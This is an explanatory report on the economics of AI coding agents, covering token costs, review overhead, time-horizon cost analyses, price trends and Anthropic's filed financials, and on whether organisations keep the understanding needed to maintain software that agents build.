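# Whether AI software engineering stays affordable, and who maintains and understands what it builds

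## The two questions, and what software needs after it is built

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and repairing computer programs. Until recently people did almost all of it, but since 2025 a growing part has been done by coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase (a program's whole source code), edit it, run tests and repeat until they judge a task done. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code, and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also reported that the share of projects showing agent activity on GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's software, had more than doubled since late 2025.

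The two questions are whether AI software engineering will stay affordable for everyone who comes to depend on it, and whether people will still be able to understand, steer and repair the systems it produces.

### What "affordable" and "understand" can mean

An agent can cost less than an engineer, which is what people usually mean when they call agents affordable, and still be too expensive for a small organisation. Suppose a repair costs $300 with an agent and $3,000 with a contractor. A bank that would have hired the contractor saves $2,700, but a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings, and would have made the repair for nothing, has a new bill of $300. Customers can also lose access to an agent whatever its price, for example because the supplier closes the product or a government forbids the sale.

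"Understand" has several meanings too. Explaining a system means describing its parts and why they are there. Changing it safely also requires knowing what else depends on the part being changed. Repairing it under pressure is a third ability, needed when the system is down, customers are waiting, and the fault is in code that nobody has opened for a year. An engineer who can explain a system may be unable to repair it during an outage, and an operator can restart a server from a memorised routine without knowing why it works. One employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026), in *Skills for the future software profession*, use the term cognitive debt for the gradual loss of understanding behind such days.

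### Why software is never finished

Both questions matter much more because programs need work after they are built. A program from 1990 is the same text today, but the machines, laws and businesses around it have changed, and its users want more from it. Maintenance here means all work on software after its first release. *Guidance on Software Maintenance*, a 1983 manual for federal agencies from the US National Bureau of Standards, describes the aim as keeping a system "operational and responsive" once it is in use.

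The manual uses the three kinds of maintenance that E. Burton Swanson proposed in 1976. Corrective maintenance fixes faults, such as an online shop charging for delivery twice when a customer presses the back button. Adaptive maintenance adjusts a program to changes around it, such as a new tax rule, a new operating system or a bank's new file format. Changes in the law often come with a deadline, and the manual warns that they can be "a nightmare" in a program that does not keep its rules in separate modules. Perfective maintenance improves something that already works, as when the shop adds a payment method, speeds up its search page, or tidies its code so that the next engineer can follow it. SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in a reference guide for the profession, lists preventive maintenance as a fourth kind, while the 1983 manual counts such tidying as perfective.

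In earlier reports cited by the National Bureau of Standards, federal managers estimated that 60% to 70% of all resources for application software went to maintenance. Figures like this are the basis for the common claim that most of the cost of software comes after release. This is an old estimate by managers about government systems, and it depends heavily on how maintenance is defined. The Bureau counts new features added to a running system as maintenance, and acknowledges that not everyone agrees. If maintenance takes 65% of resources and perfective work makes up 60% of maintenance, then fixing faults and adapting to outside changes take only about a quarter of the total.

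The 60% comes from a survey that Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins published in 1978. Sixty-nine maintenance managers classified 60.3% of their effort as perfective, 18.2% as adaptive and 17.4% as corrective. A survey of 487 companies by the same group found similar shares, 65% perfective and 17% corrective, according to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. Textbooks repeated these numbers for decades.

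Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) then classified the actual changes between versions of three products in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*: a commercial real-time program, the core of the Linux operating system, and GCC, a set of compilers (programs that turn source code into runnable form). Corrective changes made up 53.4% or 56.7%, depending on the unit of counting, which is more than three times the managers' figure. They suspect that the managers' figure was too low. Fewer than half of the managers surveyed said their answer rested on reasonably accurate data, and a manager has some reason to play down faults.

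The managers estimated hours while the later study counted changes, so the two results may not be comparable. Schach and colleagues answer that a corrective change takes about 1.8 times the effort of a perfective change of comparable size, so converting to hours would widen the gap. But that holds only when the changes are of comparable size, and a new feature is often far larger than a bug fix. Operating systems and compilers are also a poor guide to payroll software. Repairs could therefore be a sixth of maintenance or more than half, and we can't tell which from the existing figures. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* advises taking the textbook percentages "with a grain of salt" and adds that there are no others.

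There is better evidence that most engineers were changing existing software before agents arrived. Roychoudhury and colleagues say so in their summary of two round-tables of researchers and practitioners.

Two regularities known as Lehman's laws are meant to explain why this work never stops. Meir Lehman began studying programming at IBM in 1969. *A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) drew on the history of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. The law of continuing change holds that a system in use keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to replace it. A payroll program, for example, pays everyone the wrong amount if nobody updates it when tax rates change.

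The law of increasing complexity (originally called "increasing entropy") holds that each change damages a program's structure unless someone works specifically to prevent it. Suppose a shop gives members free delivery, then makes an exception for members abroad, then suspends both rules for a sale weekend. The next programmer has to know about all three changes before modifying the code that sets delivery prices.

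Belady and Lehman needed a number for complexity and chose a crude one. For release $R$ they computed

$$C_R = \frac{MH_R}{M_R}$$

where $M_R$ is the number of modules (separate units of code) in the system and $MH_R$ is the number that engineers had to handle for that release. If a release touches 1,000 modules out of 5,000, its complexity is 0.2; a rising value means that each round of changes disturbs more of the system. They themselves called the definition "clearly inadequate". Their data on growth are more striking. Most releases added no more than about 400 modules, and the three that went beyond this all brought trouble. One needed an unplanned clean-up release, the other two ran late and performed poorly, and after one of those the system split in two.

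Later research supports the first law, continuing change, more than the second, increasing complexity. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews four decades of tests. Of the nine main studies of open-source software that it lists, all confirmed the first law and eight rejected the second. But several of those studies measured only size, and inferred from accelerating growth that changes could not be getting harder. The second law also makes an exception: complexity need not rise if maintainers tidy the code as they go. This exception makes the law hard to refute, which is a weakness in a scientific law, but the law is still useful as practical advice because somebody has to do the tidying.

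Lehman later restricted his laws to programs that take part in some human activity, such as payroll and booking systems. A program that computes square roots to a fixed specification is an exception because it can be finished, but most of the software that organisations depend on can't be finished in this way.

### How a coding agent works, and how people pay for it

The 1983 manual breaks a change into fifteen steps, from deciding that the change is needed to reviewing the result after installation. Writing and debugging the code is step eight. Early AI tools helped only with that step, by suggesting lines for an engineer to copy. An agent also does much of the analysis before that step and the testing after it.

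An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, which carries out commands. Suppose an engineer writes that the export button on a web page has stopped working. The model might first output a command to search the codebase for the word "export". The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then outputs a command to open one of the files, then an edit, then a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the input, and the model uses it to produce the next edit. The loop ends when it reaches a limit, when the model outputs a message that the task is done, or when a person intervenes.

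Anthropic describes a harder case from its own operations. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate the ongoing problem, with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days.

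After the loop, a person, another model or both review the proposed change and decide whether to merge it, that is, add it to the shared codebase. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on AI systems that help build AI, describes agents that merge code under step-by-step human review and others that do so nearly on their own. It makes sense to count cost per accepted change, meaning one that passes review and is merged, because rejected changes also use money and attention. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so part of the gain never reached the firms' output.

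Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. Providers measure inference in tokens, which are pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Both the model's input and its output count, and on each round of the loop the input includes everything gathered so far. A long task can therefore use far more tokens than the finished code contains.

Customers pay in two main ways. A subscription charges a fixed monthly fee, normally with a cap on use. Metered billing charges for each token, at a list price that the provider sets for its API (the connection through which other programs call the model). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applied those list prices to use by the company's own staff. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000. A metered bill depends on use as much as on price. OpenAI's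 *How agents are transforming work* reported that median use in the company's engineering department was 27 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

Most frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) run only on computers that the provider controls or approves. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on suitable hardware. Users still pay for machines and electricity, but no supplier can raise the price of their copy or switch it off.

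### How much agents do now

As of December 2026, agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some finish much longer ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reported in July on week-long tasks in MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI. The agent has to write its own version of a program from scratch, but it can feed inputs to the original and see the outputs. This suits agents because the original shows them the correct output for every input they try. Everyday work is messier, and OpenAI found that among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still needed a human to step in at least once.

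AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experiments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that some engineers at the two companies had stopped writing code themselves by January. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and engineers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

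Nobody has measured AI's share of new code for the industry as a whole. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 professionals estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025.

The share of lines that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, which is much lower than the share of its code that Claude writes (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The line counts do show how fast the amount of software is growing. Programmers and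 agents recorded about a billion changes on GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026, according to Anthropic, they were recording 275 million a week. Someone will need to maintain much of that code.

An organisation whose people can still read, change and repair its software can maintain it without AI when prices rise or access ends, even if the work is slow. Once it has lost those people, it must pay what the AI supplier asks, and if the supplier cannot or will not sell, nobody can fix the software.

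## What a task done by AI costs, compared with an engineer

A rise in AI prices hurts an organisation only to the extent that the supplier's bill makes up the cost of its software. Usually a person also reads the agent's work before merging it, and some attempts fail. A simple formula combines these costs:

$$\text{cost per accepted change} = \frac{c + r}{p}$$

Here $c$ is the token cost of one attempt, $r$ is the cost of a person's time to review it, and $p$ is the chance that the reviewer accepts it. Dividing by $p$ accounts for rejected attempts. If reviewers accept half of all attempts, the team pays for an average of two attempts for each change it merges.

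These numbers are invented for illustration. Each attempt uses $5 of tokens and takes an engineer 20 minutes to review. The engineer costs $120 an hour, so each review costs $40. If half of the attempts pass, an accepted change costs (5 + 40) / 0.5 = $90. Making the change by hand would cost $480 if it took the engineer four hours.

Tripling the price of tokens raises the $90 cost to only $110, because most of the money goes to the reviewer. If the firm drops human review and relies on automatic tests, and the tests still pass half of the attempts, an accepted change costs $10, or $30 once the token price triples. That is much less than with a reviewer at either price, but the firm's costs now rise in proportion to its supplier's prices.

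Review also limits which tasks are worth delegating. If the engineer could make a change in 15 minutes, a 20-minute review costs more than doing the job by hand, even if the tokens are free.

The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, which is too optimistic. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test set. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed on 100. Those 100 failures would be very unlikely if attempts were independent and had the same chance of success. Some tasks are beyond a given agent, and retrying them wastes money.

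A cautious team might therefore let the agent try once and give its failures to an engineer. If $h$ is the engineer's cost for the whole task, the expected cost is

$$c + r + (1 - p)\,h$$

With the same numbers, the cost is $45 + 0.5 × $480 = $285 per change. The same agent, at the same prices, can therefore cost $90 or $285 per change, depending on whether it fails by chance or because it can't do the task.

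The comparison should also include maintenance. All code has maintenance costs, whoever wrote it, so only the difference between the agent's and the engineer's matters. In the $90 example, the agent stays cheaper until its code costs $390 more to maintain than the engineer's would have. That is three and a quarter hours of an engineer's time over the life of the change, and an engineer can spend that long in one afternoon trying to understand a single confusing piece of code.

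### Why agents use so many tokens

Most of the token cost comes from resending earlier text, because every request contains the whole conversation so far. In an example from Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, fixing a failing test takes five requests, each longer than the last.

An agent typically takes in tens of thousands of tokens per turn and produces a few hundred. Output tokens cost about five times as much as input tokens because the model produces them one at a time. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that input made up most of the cost. On average, an agent's task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code.

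Caching makes it affordable to send the same tokens repeatedly. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as a recent one, the server reuses the work it has already done on them, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for them. Storing new tokens in the cache costs more than the normal input price, up to twice as much, but this charge applies only once per token while the cache lasts.

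If a session starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each request, the conversation is 98,000 tokens long by the fortieth request. Because the agent resends the conversation with each request, it has sent 2.36 million tokens in total. *The Economics of Claude Code*, a guide by the consultancy Zivtech, lists April 2026 prices for Claude Opus 4.6 of $5 per million input tokens, $6.25 to store a million in the cache and $0.50 to reread a million from it. At those prices, the input costs $11.80 without caching and $1.74 with it. Splitting the work into two sessions of 20 requests would cut the total sent to 1.56 million tokens, provided the second session doesn't need what the first one read.

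The saving from caching is easy to lose. By default, Anthropic's cache expires after an hour without a request for subscribers, and after five minutes for customers on metered billing. By Zivtech's figures, the next turn in a 100,000-token session costs about 5 cents if the cache is still there and 63 cents if it has expired. Switching models mid-session also loses the saving, because each model has its own cache.

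Agents also spend money on work that doesn't help solve the problem. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases the difference was thirtyfold. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

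Agents were also bad at stopping when they couldn't solve a problem. Models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi K2. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at stopping.

This cost is hard to predict. Problems that human experts rated as harder tended to use more tokens, but the link was modest (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match). The models' own forecasts of their token use were not much better, and were consistently too low.

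Cutting the text an agent reads can make a task more expensive. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of what an engineer's token spending measures, cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in the output of an agent's tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. The paper also cites an experiment that kept the model, the feature and the review process fixed and changed only the harness, the ordinary program that runs the model in a loop. The cost per merged feature varied about 2.5-fold.

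Clearer instructions reduce token use. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times and found that cutting a full specification down to a one-line request raised token use by 29.7%, with increases ranging from 13% to 115% depending on the task. On a $5 attempt, a 30% increase costs $1.50, as much as 45 seconds of the engineer's time in the earlier example. The token savings alone therefore rarely justify the time spent writing a careful specification, but it is worth writing if it makes the agent more likely to succeed or the review quicker.

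### Whether the best agents are becoming more expensive

Agents now take on much longer tasks than they did a year ago, and longer tasks need more tokens. If the cost grows faster than the amount of work done, the most capable agents could cost more than the engineers they replace.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half of the time. Time horizons have been growing exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked how the "hourly" cost had changed, which he defined as the cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a two-hour task costs $20 to attempt, its hourly cost is $10.

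Ord used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grew with its budget. If $T(C)$ is the horizon that a model reaches with a budget of $C$ per task, the hourly cost is $C / T(C)$. At small budgets the horizon grows faster than the spending, so the hourly cost falls. At larger budgets the horizon levels off and the hourly cost rises. Ord's "sweet spot" is the budget with the lowest hourly cost, where spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by 1%. His "saturation point" is the larger budget at which lengthening the horizon by 1% takes 10% more money. He admits that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary.

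At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost far more near the limit of the task lengths they can handle. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it can complete half of the time. Ord points out that this is a lot to pay for an agent that fails on the other half.

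The models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would describe what is possible at great expense, and practical use would fall further and further behind it. He also warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, an older and expensive model, so their true costs could be several times lower.

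A critic replied in 2026 with METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. The critic took the tasks that each model had completed near its own time horizon and divided the token cost by what a person would have cost. The ratio was about 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. When the critic counted a run as a success only if it cost less than one thirty-second of the human price, the horizon still doubled about every three months.

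The two analyses reach different results because the budget in METR's chart is a limit on spending, and most tasks cost much less than the limit. Suppose the limit rises from $1 to $10 per task. Easy tasks still cost a few cents, but the agent can now finish some four-hour tasks that need nearly the full $10. Those extra successes might raise the calculated horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method would then divide the full $10 by 1.6 hours, although a typical 1.6-hour task costs far less than $10.

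GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the critic found that the method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it can also create a false trend.

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, and agents may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. Including failed runs changed little for most models, but it raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3. The critic also had to estimate costs from total token counts, because METR's data don't separate input tokens from output tokens.

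The critic's analysis is stronger because it uses the cost of actual runs and covers more models, including newer ones. But Ord is still right that extra spending brings sharply diminishing returns once a model nears its limit, so tasks an agent can only just manage may be poor value.

Neither analysis includes human review. In the earlier example, 3% of the engineer's $480 is about $14, close to the tripled token price of $15. At that price, an accepted change costs about $109, and nearly three-quarters of that cost is still for the reviewer.

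### When an engineer is the better buy

In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that shows these diminishing returns. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a human would with the same money. The agent gives better value up to that budget, beyond which the human does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, over 82 records. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of human work for each 1% of extra speed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,500 per 1%, which METR calls highly uncertain.

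METR then gave six models the code from record 78, access to 32 powerful chips, and up to $10,000 each for tokens and computing time. The apparent gains from two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two strongest were Claude Opus 4.8, which made the training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. At the human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

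The project's maintainer judged about 70% of the two strongest models' ideas good enough to merge. He would have rejected others as brittle. For example, one idea was to stop part of the training just before the finish, which worked only because the agent had tuned it to that exact target. The ideas worth merging accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

In most runs, experiments on the chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost, and tokens were a small part. METR suspects that its set-up encouraged waste, but doubts that a less wasteful one would change the result much. The agents found most of their improvements early, and further spending brought little.

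The test is weak evidence about ordinary software work, because the contestants had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies and a typical company codebase is full of them. METR also tested agents working alone, and an engineer using an agent may do better than either would alone.

The models METR tested are also old by now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that they did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were all out when the article appeared. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which should lengthen its expenditure horizon. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models' abilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. METR expects agents eventually to be the better buy at any budget, at which point the expenditure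 horizon will have no meaning.

### What companies pay

Bills are still small at most companies. Anthropic says Claude Code costs its business customers an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month. The cost stays below $30 a day for 90% of users. At $120 an hour, $13 pays for six and a half minutes of an engineer's time.

These bills have been growing quickly. The mid-2025 version of the same guidance, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*, gave an average of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month. Rojas (2026), in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer*, reports that the daily figure changed to $13 on 15 April 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson said that prices had not changed and that the new figure reflected real usage.

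The monthly cost rose more than the daily cost. Dividing the monthly cost by the daily cost suggests that the average developer went from about 9 days of use a month to between 12 and 19, although Anthropic may not have counted days the same way both times.

Claude Code can run a team of agents on one job, each with its own copy of the context. Anthropic estimates that such teams use about seven times as many tokens as a normal session when each agent plans its work first. A firm where a few engineers run teams all day can therefore pay well above the average of $13 per head.

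A fixed-fee subscription leaves the provider with the cost of heavy use up to a cap, while a metered contract passes that cost to the customer. On Anthropic's team plans, for example, each seat's allowance resets every five hours and every week, and a company can buy credits for use beyond it. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported in June that suppliers of coding agents were moving from charging per seat to charging for use. It added that many of them don't explain clearly how they count tokens, which makes bills hard to predict.

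In its November 2026 report, OpenAI put its median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day, four times the mid-August figure. That fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

These sums are list prices, and OpenAI may spend much less to run its own models. News reports tend to present the sums as money spent, as when Fortune (2026) described the August figure as computing costs. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $600,000, twice the $300,000 that METR takes as a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher.

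According to the same November report, OpenAI's agents in October completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The expected cost depends heavily on these success rates. For a three-hour task, an engineer's time costs $360, while tokens and review cost $45, as in the first example. If the agent tries once and an engineer takes over when it fails, the expected cost is about $121 at a 79% success rate, $239 at 46% and $315 at 25%. The saving therefore falls from two-thirds to an eighth. These figures assume that a reviewer would accept every task that OpenAI counted as complete, and that the engineer gains nothing from a failed attempt.

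Gartner also forecast in its June report that AI coding costs will exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It gives no salary figure or calculation. It assumes that usage-based billing will spread, suppliers will raise prices to pay for their data centres and become profitable, and today's light users will become regular ones.

Published bills allow a rough check of the forecast. The average Claude Code bill is about $200 a month, and it would have to grow more than fortyfold to match a developer's salary of $100,000 a year. The bill more than tripled in the nine months or so before April 2026. If it kept tripling every nine months, it would reach about $10,000 a month by the end of 2028. The forecast therefore assumes that growth continues at this early pace for nearly three more years, but companies have good reason to limit their use before then.

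A second forecast accounts for only part of that growth. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that the inference cost of each agentic workflow would rise more than fivefold through 2028, because agents will use more tokens and more powerful models even as the price of a given capability falls. A fivefold increase would raise a bill of $200 a month to $1,000, or $12,000 a year. For that bill to match a $100,000 salary, each developer would also have to run about eight times as many workflows.

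If that happened, the bill for agents would exceed the engineer's salary because the agents were doing far more work, and each task could still cost less than if an engineer did it. It is harder to tell whether the extra work would be worth buying. According to Gartner, most organisations can't yet measure what their spending on coding agents does for the business.

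## Whether today's prices can last

Gartner's forecast of rising bills assumes that AI suppliers will raise their prices. So far, a fixed capability, such as solving a given set of bugs at a given success rate, has become cheaper every year, but the best model on sale has tended to cost more to run than the previous year's best. A customer's total bill also depends on use, and most customers use far more than they did a year ago.

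### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to reach a given score on three benchmarks (standard tests): hard science questions, competition mathematics, and the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the test by the lowest price at which anyone sold those tokens. This method counts the whole cost of the test, because newer models often cost less per token but use many more tokens. They then fitted an equation of this form:

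$$\log(\text{cost}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2\,t$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Since $t$ is time, $\beta_2$ shows how the cost of the same score changes from year to year.

Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. That rate applies to buyers who always chose well, because the calculation leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. Across all models, the cost fell about half as fast. The estimate for software is the least reliable because it uses only 21 prices for 19 models, compared with 138 prices for the science questions.

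Some of this decline would be hard to reverse. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so companies that host one can't charge much more than it costs to run without losing customers to another host. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used the fall in open-weight prices to measure falling costs, removed the part due to cheaper hardware, and attributed the remaining threefold yearly decline to better algorithms. Sellers have no reason to go back to less efficient algorithms, even if they restore profit margins they gave up in a price war.

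Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives a similar estimate, "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. In one of its examples, an OpenAI model from April 2025 needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. An OpenAI model from December 2025 needed about 5 million for the same score. The newer model's tokens cost more each, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months.

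Epoch AI also gives reasons why the decline might slow. Much of it comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and below some size a model may be unable to work as a general agent. These small models also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. Everyday maintenance involves codebases unlike those in any benchmark, so the savings there could be smaller.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices fell much more slowly at the top of the market. Du grouped models mainly by price per million input tokens and fitted a steady exponential decline to each group. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models (under $0.50), every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, and every 3.59 years for flagships (above $5), which equals yearly falls of 47%, 36% and 18%.

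The flagship figure is hardly a trend, because time explains only 3% of the variation in flagship prices. Part of the result also comes from sorting models by price, since a flagship's successor is not counted as a flagship if it sells for $4. Du lists GPT-4 as a flagship, for example, but uses the drop in its successors' prices from $30 to $2 to illustrate the mid-priced group. Du also tracked the price of a token, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of reaching a given score, so the price of a flagship token can stay the same for years while the work it buys gets much better.

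### Why bills grow anyway

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the newest models on these benchmarks has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are larger and produce more text before they answer. About half of the progress on the science questions was associated with higher spending. The link between progress and spending was much weaker for software, so better coding agents don't have to be much more expensive.

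List prices for top models also rose during 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger model released later that year, costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Customers could avoid these prices by staying with an older capability, but few do. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). The price of last year's capability falls steeply, but customers who move to the newest model twice a year save little as a result.

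Falling prices can also raise a bill by themselves. Economists call this the rebound effect: people use more of something when it gets cheaper, sometimes so much more that they spend more on it in total. If a price of $P$ leads to use in proportion to $P^{-\varepsilon}$, the bill is in proportion to

$$P \times P^{-\varepsilon} = P^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls to a fifth of its current level and $\varepsilon = 1.5$, use grows about 11-fold and the bill more than doubles. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, use only slightly more than doubles and the bill falls by more than half.

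Software probably has a high $\varepsilon$. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) contrasts it with insurance claims. Processing claims faster doesn't give a company more claims to process, but a company that can build software more cheaply may build more of it. Some of that software then adds its own AI costs when people use it. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) gives the example of a trip planner that an engineer builds with an agent and that calls an AI model each time someone uses it.

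Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, based on a retention rate of roughly 900% in the company's share prospectus, cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Better models, new uses and cheaper tokens could all have contributed. Some organisations, however, have cut back on Claude Code because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*.

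### Whether investors are paying part of the price

A customer can respond to a growing bill by using less. The end of a subsidy would be harder to deal with, because it would raise the price of work the customer can't do without.

"Subsidised" can mean that a seller loses money on each request, which it can only fix by raising prices or cutting the cost of serving. It can also mean that the seller earns money on each request but not enough to pay for training its next model, in which case it could train less instead.

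Company accounts for 2025 support the claim that AI was too cheap. In early 2025, Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute (computing power) and infrastructure, according to Lorica. By the last quarter, it still took in only about 67 cents, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). To cover its compute alone that quarter, Anthropic would have had to charge about 50% more for the same use. Based on that quarter, the latest full one at the time, Anthropic's prices in early 2026 were subsidised.

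On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added figures for the third quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $1.40 | loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $2.08 | profit of $974 million |
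| Third | $17.0 billion | about $1.72 | loss of $567 million |

The ratios for the first and third quarters follow from the growth rates for compute costs in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). These costs include training new models as well as serving customers' requests.

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. It says the short-term compute costs "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If long-term contracts could have supplied the same capacity for 12% less, the quarter would have ended in profit.

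The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion is weak evidence about prices. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, most of the net loss for the year so far comes from loans that will turn into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, attributes the net loss largely to computing costs, but the $567 million operating loss already includes those costs.

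Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, drew attention to a margin that seems hard to square with any operating loss. The figures for the first half of 2026 explain it. Revenue was $16.28 billion, and the tokens that Anthropic served to customers cost it $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*:

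$$\frac{16.28 - 2.4}{16.28} \approx 85\%$$

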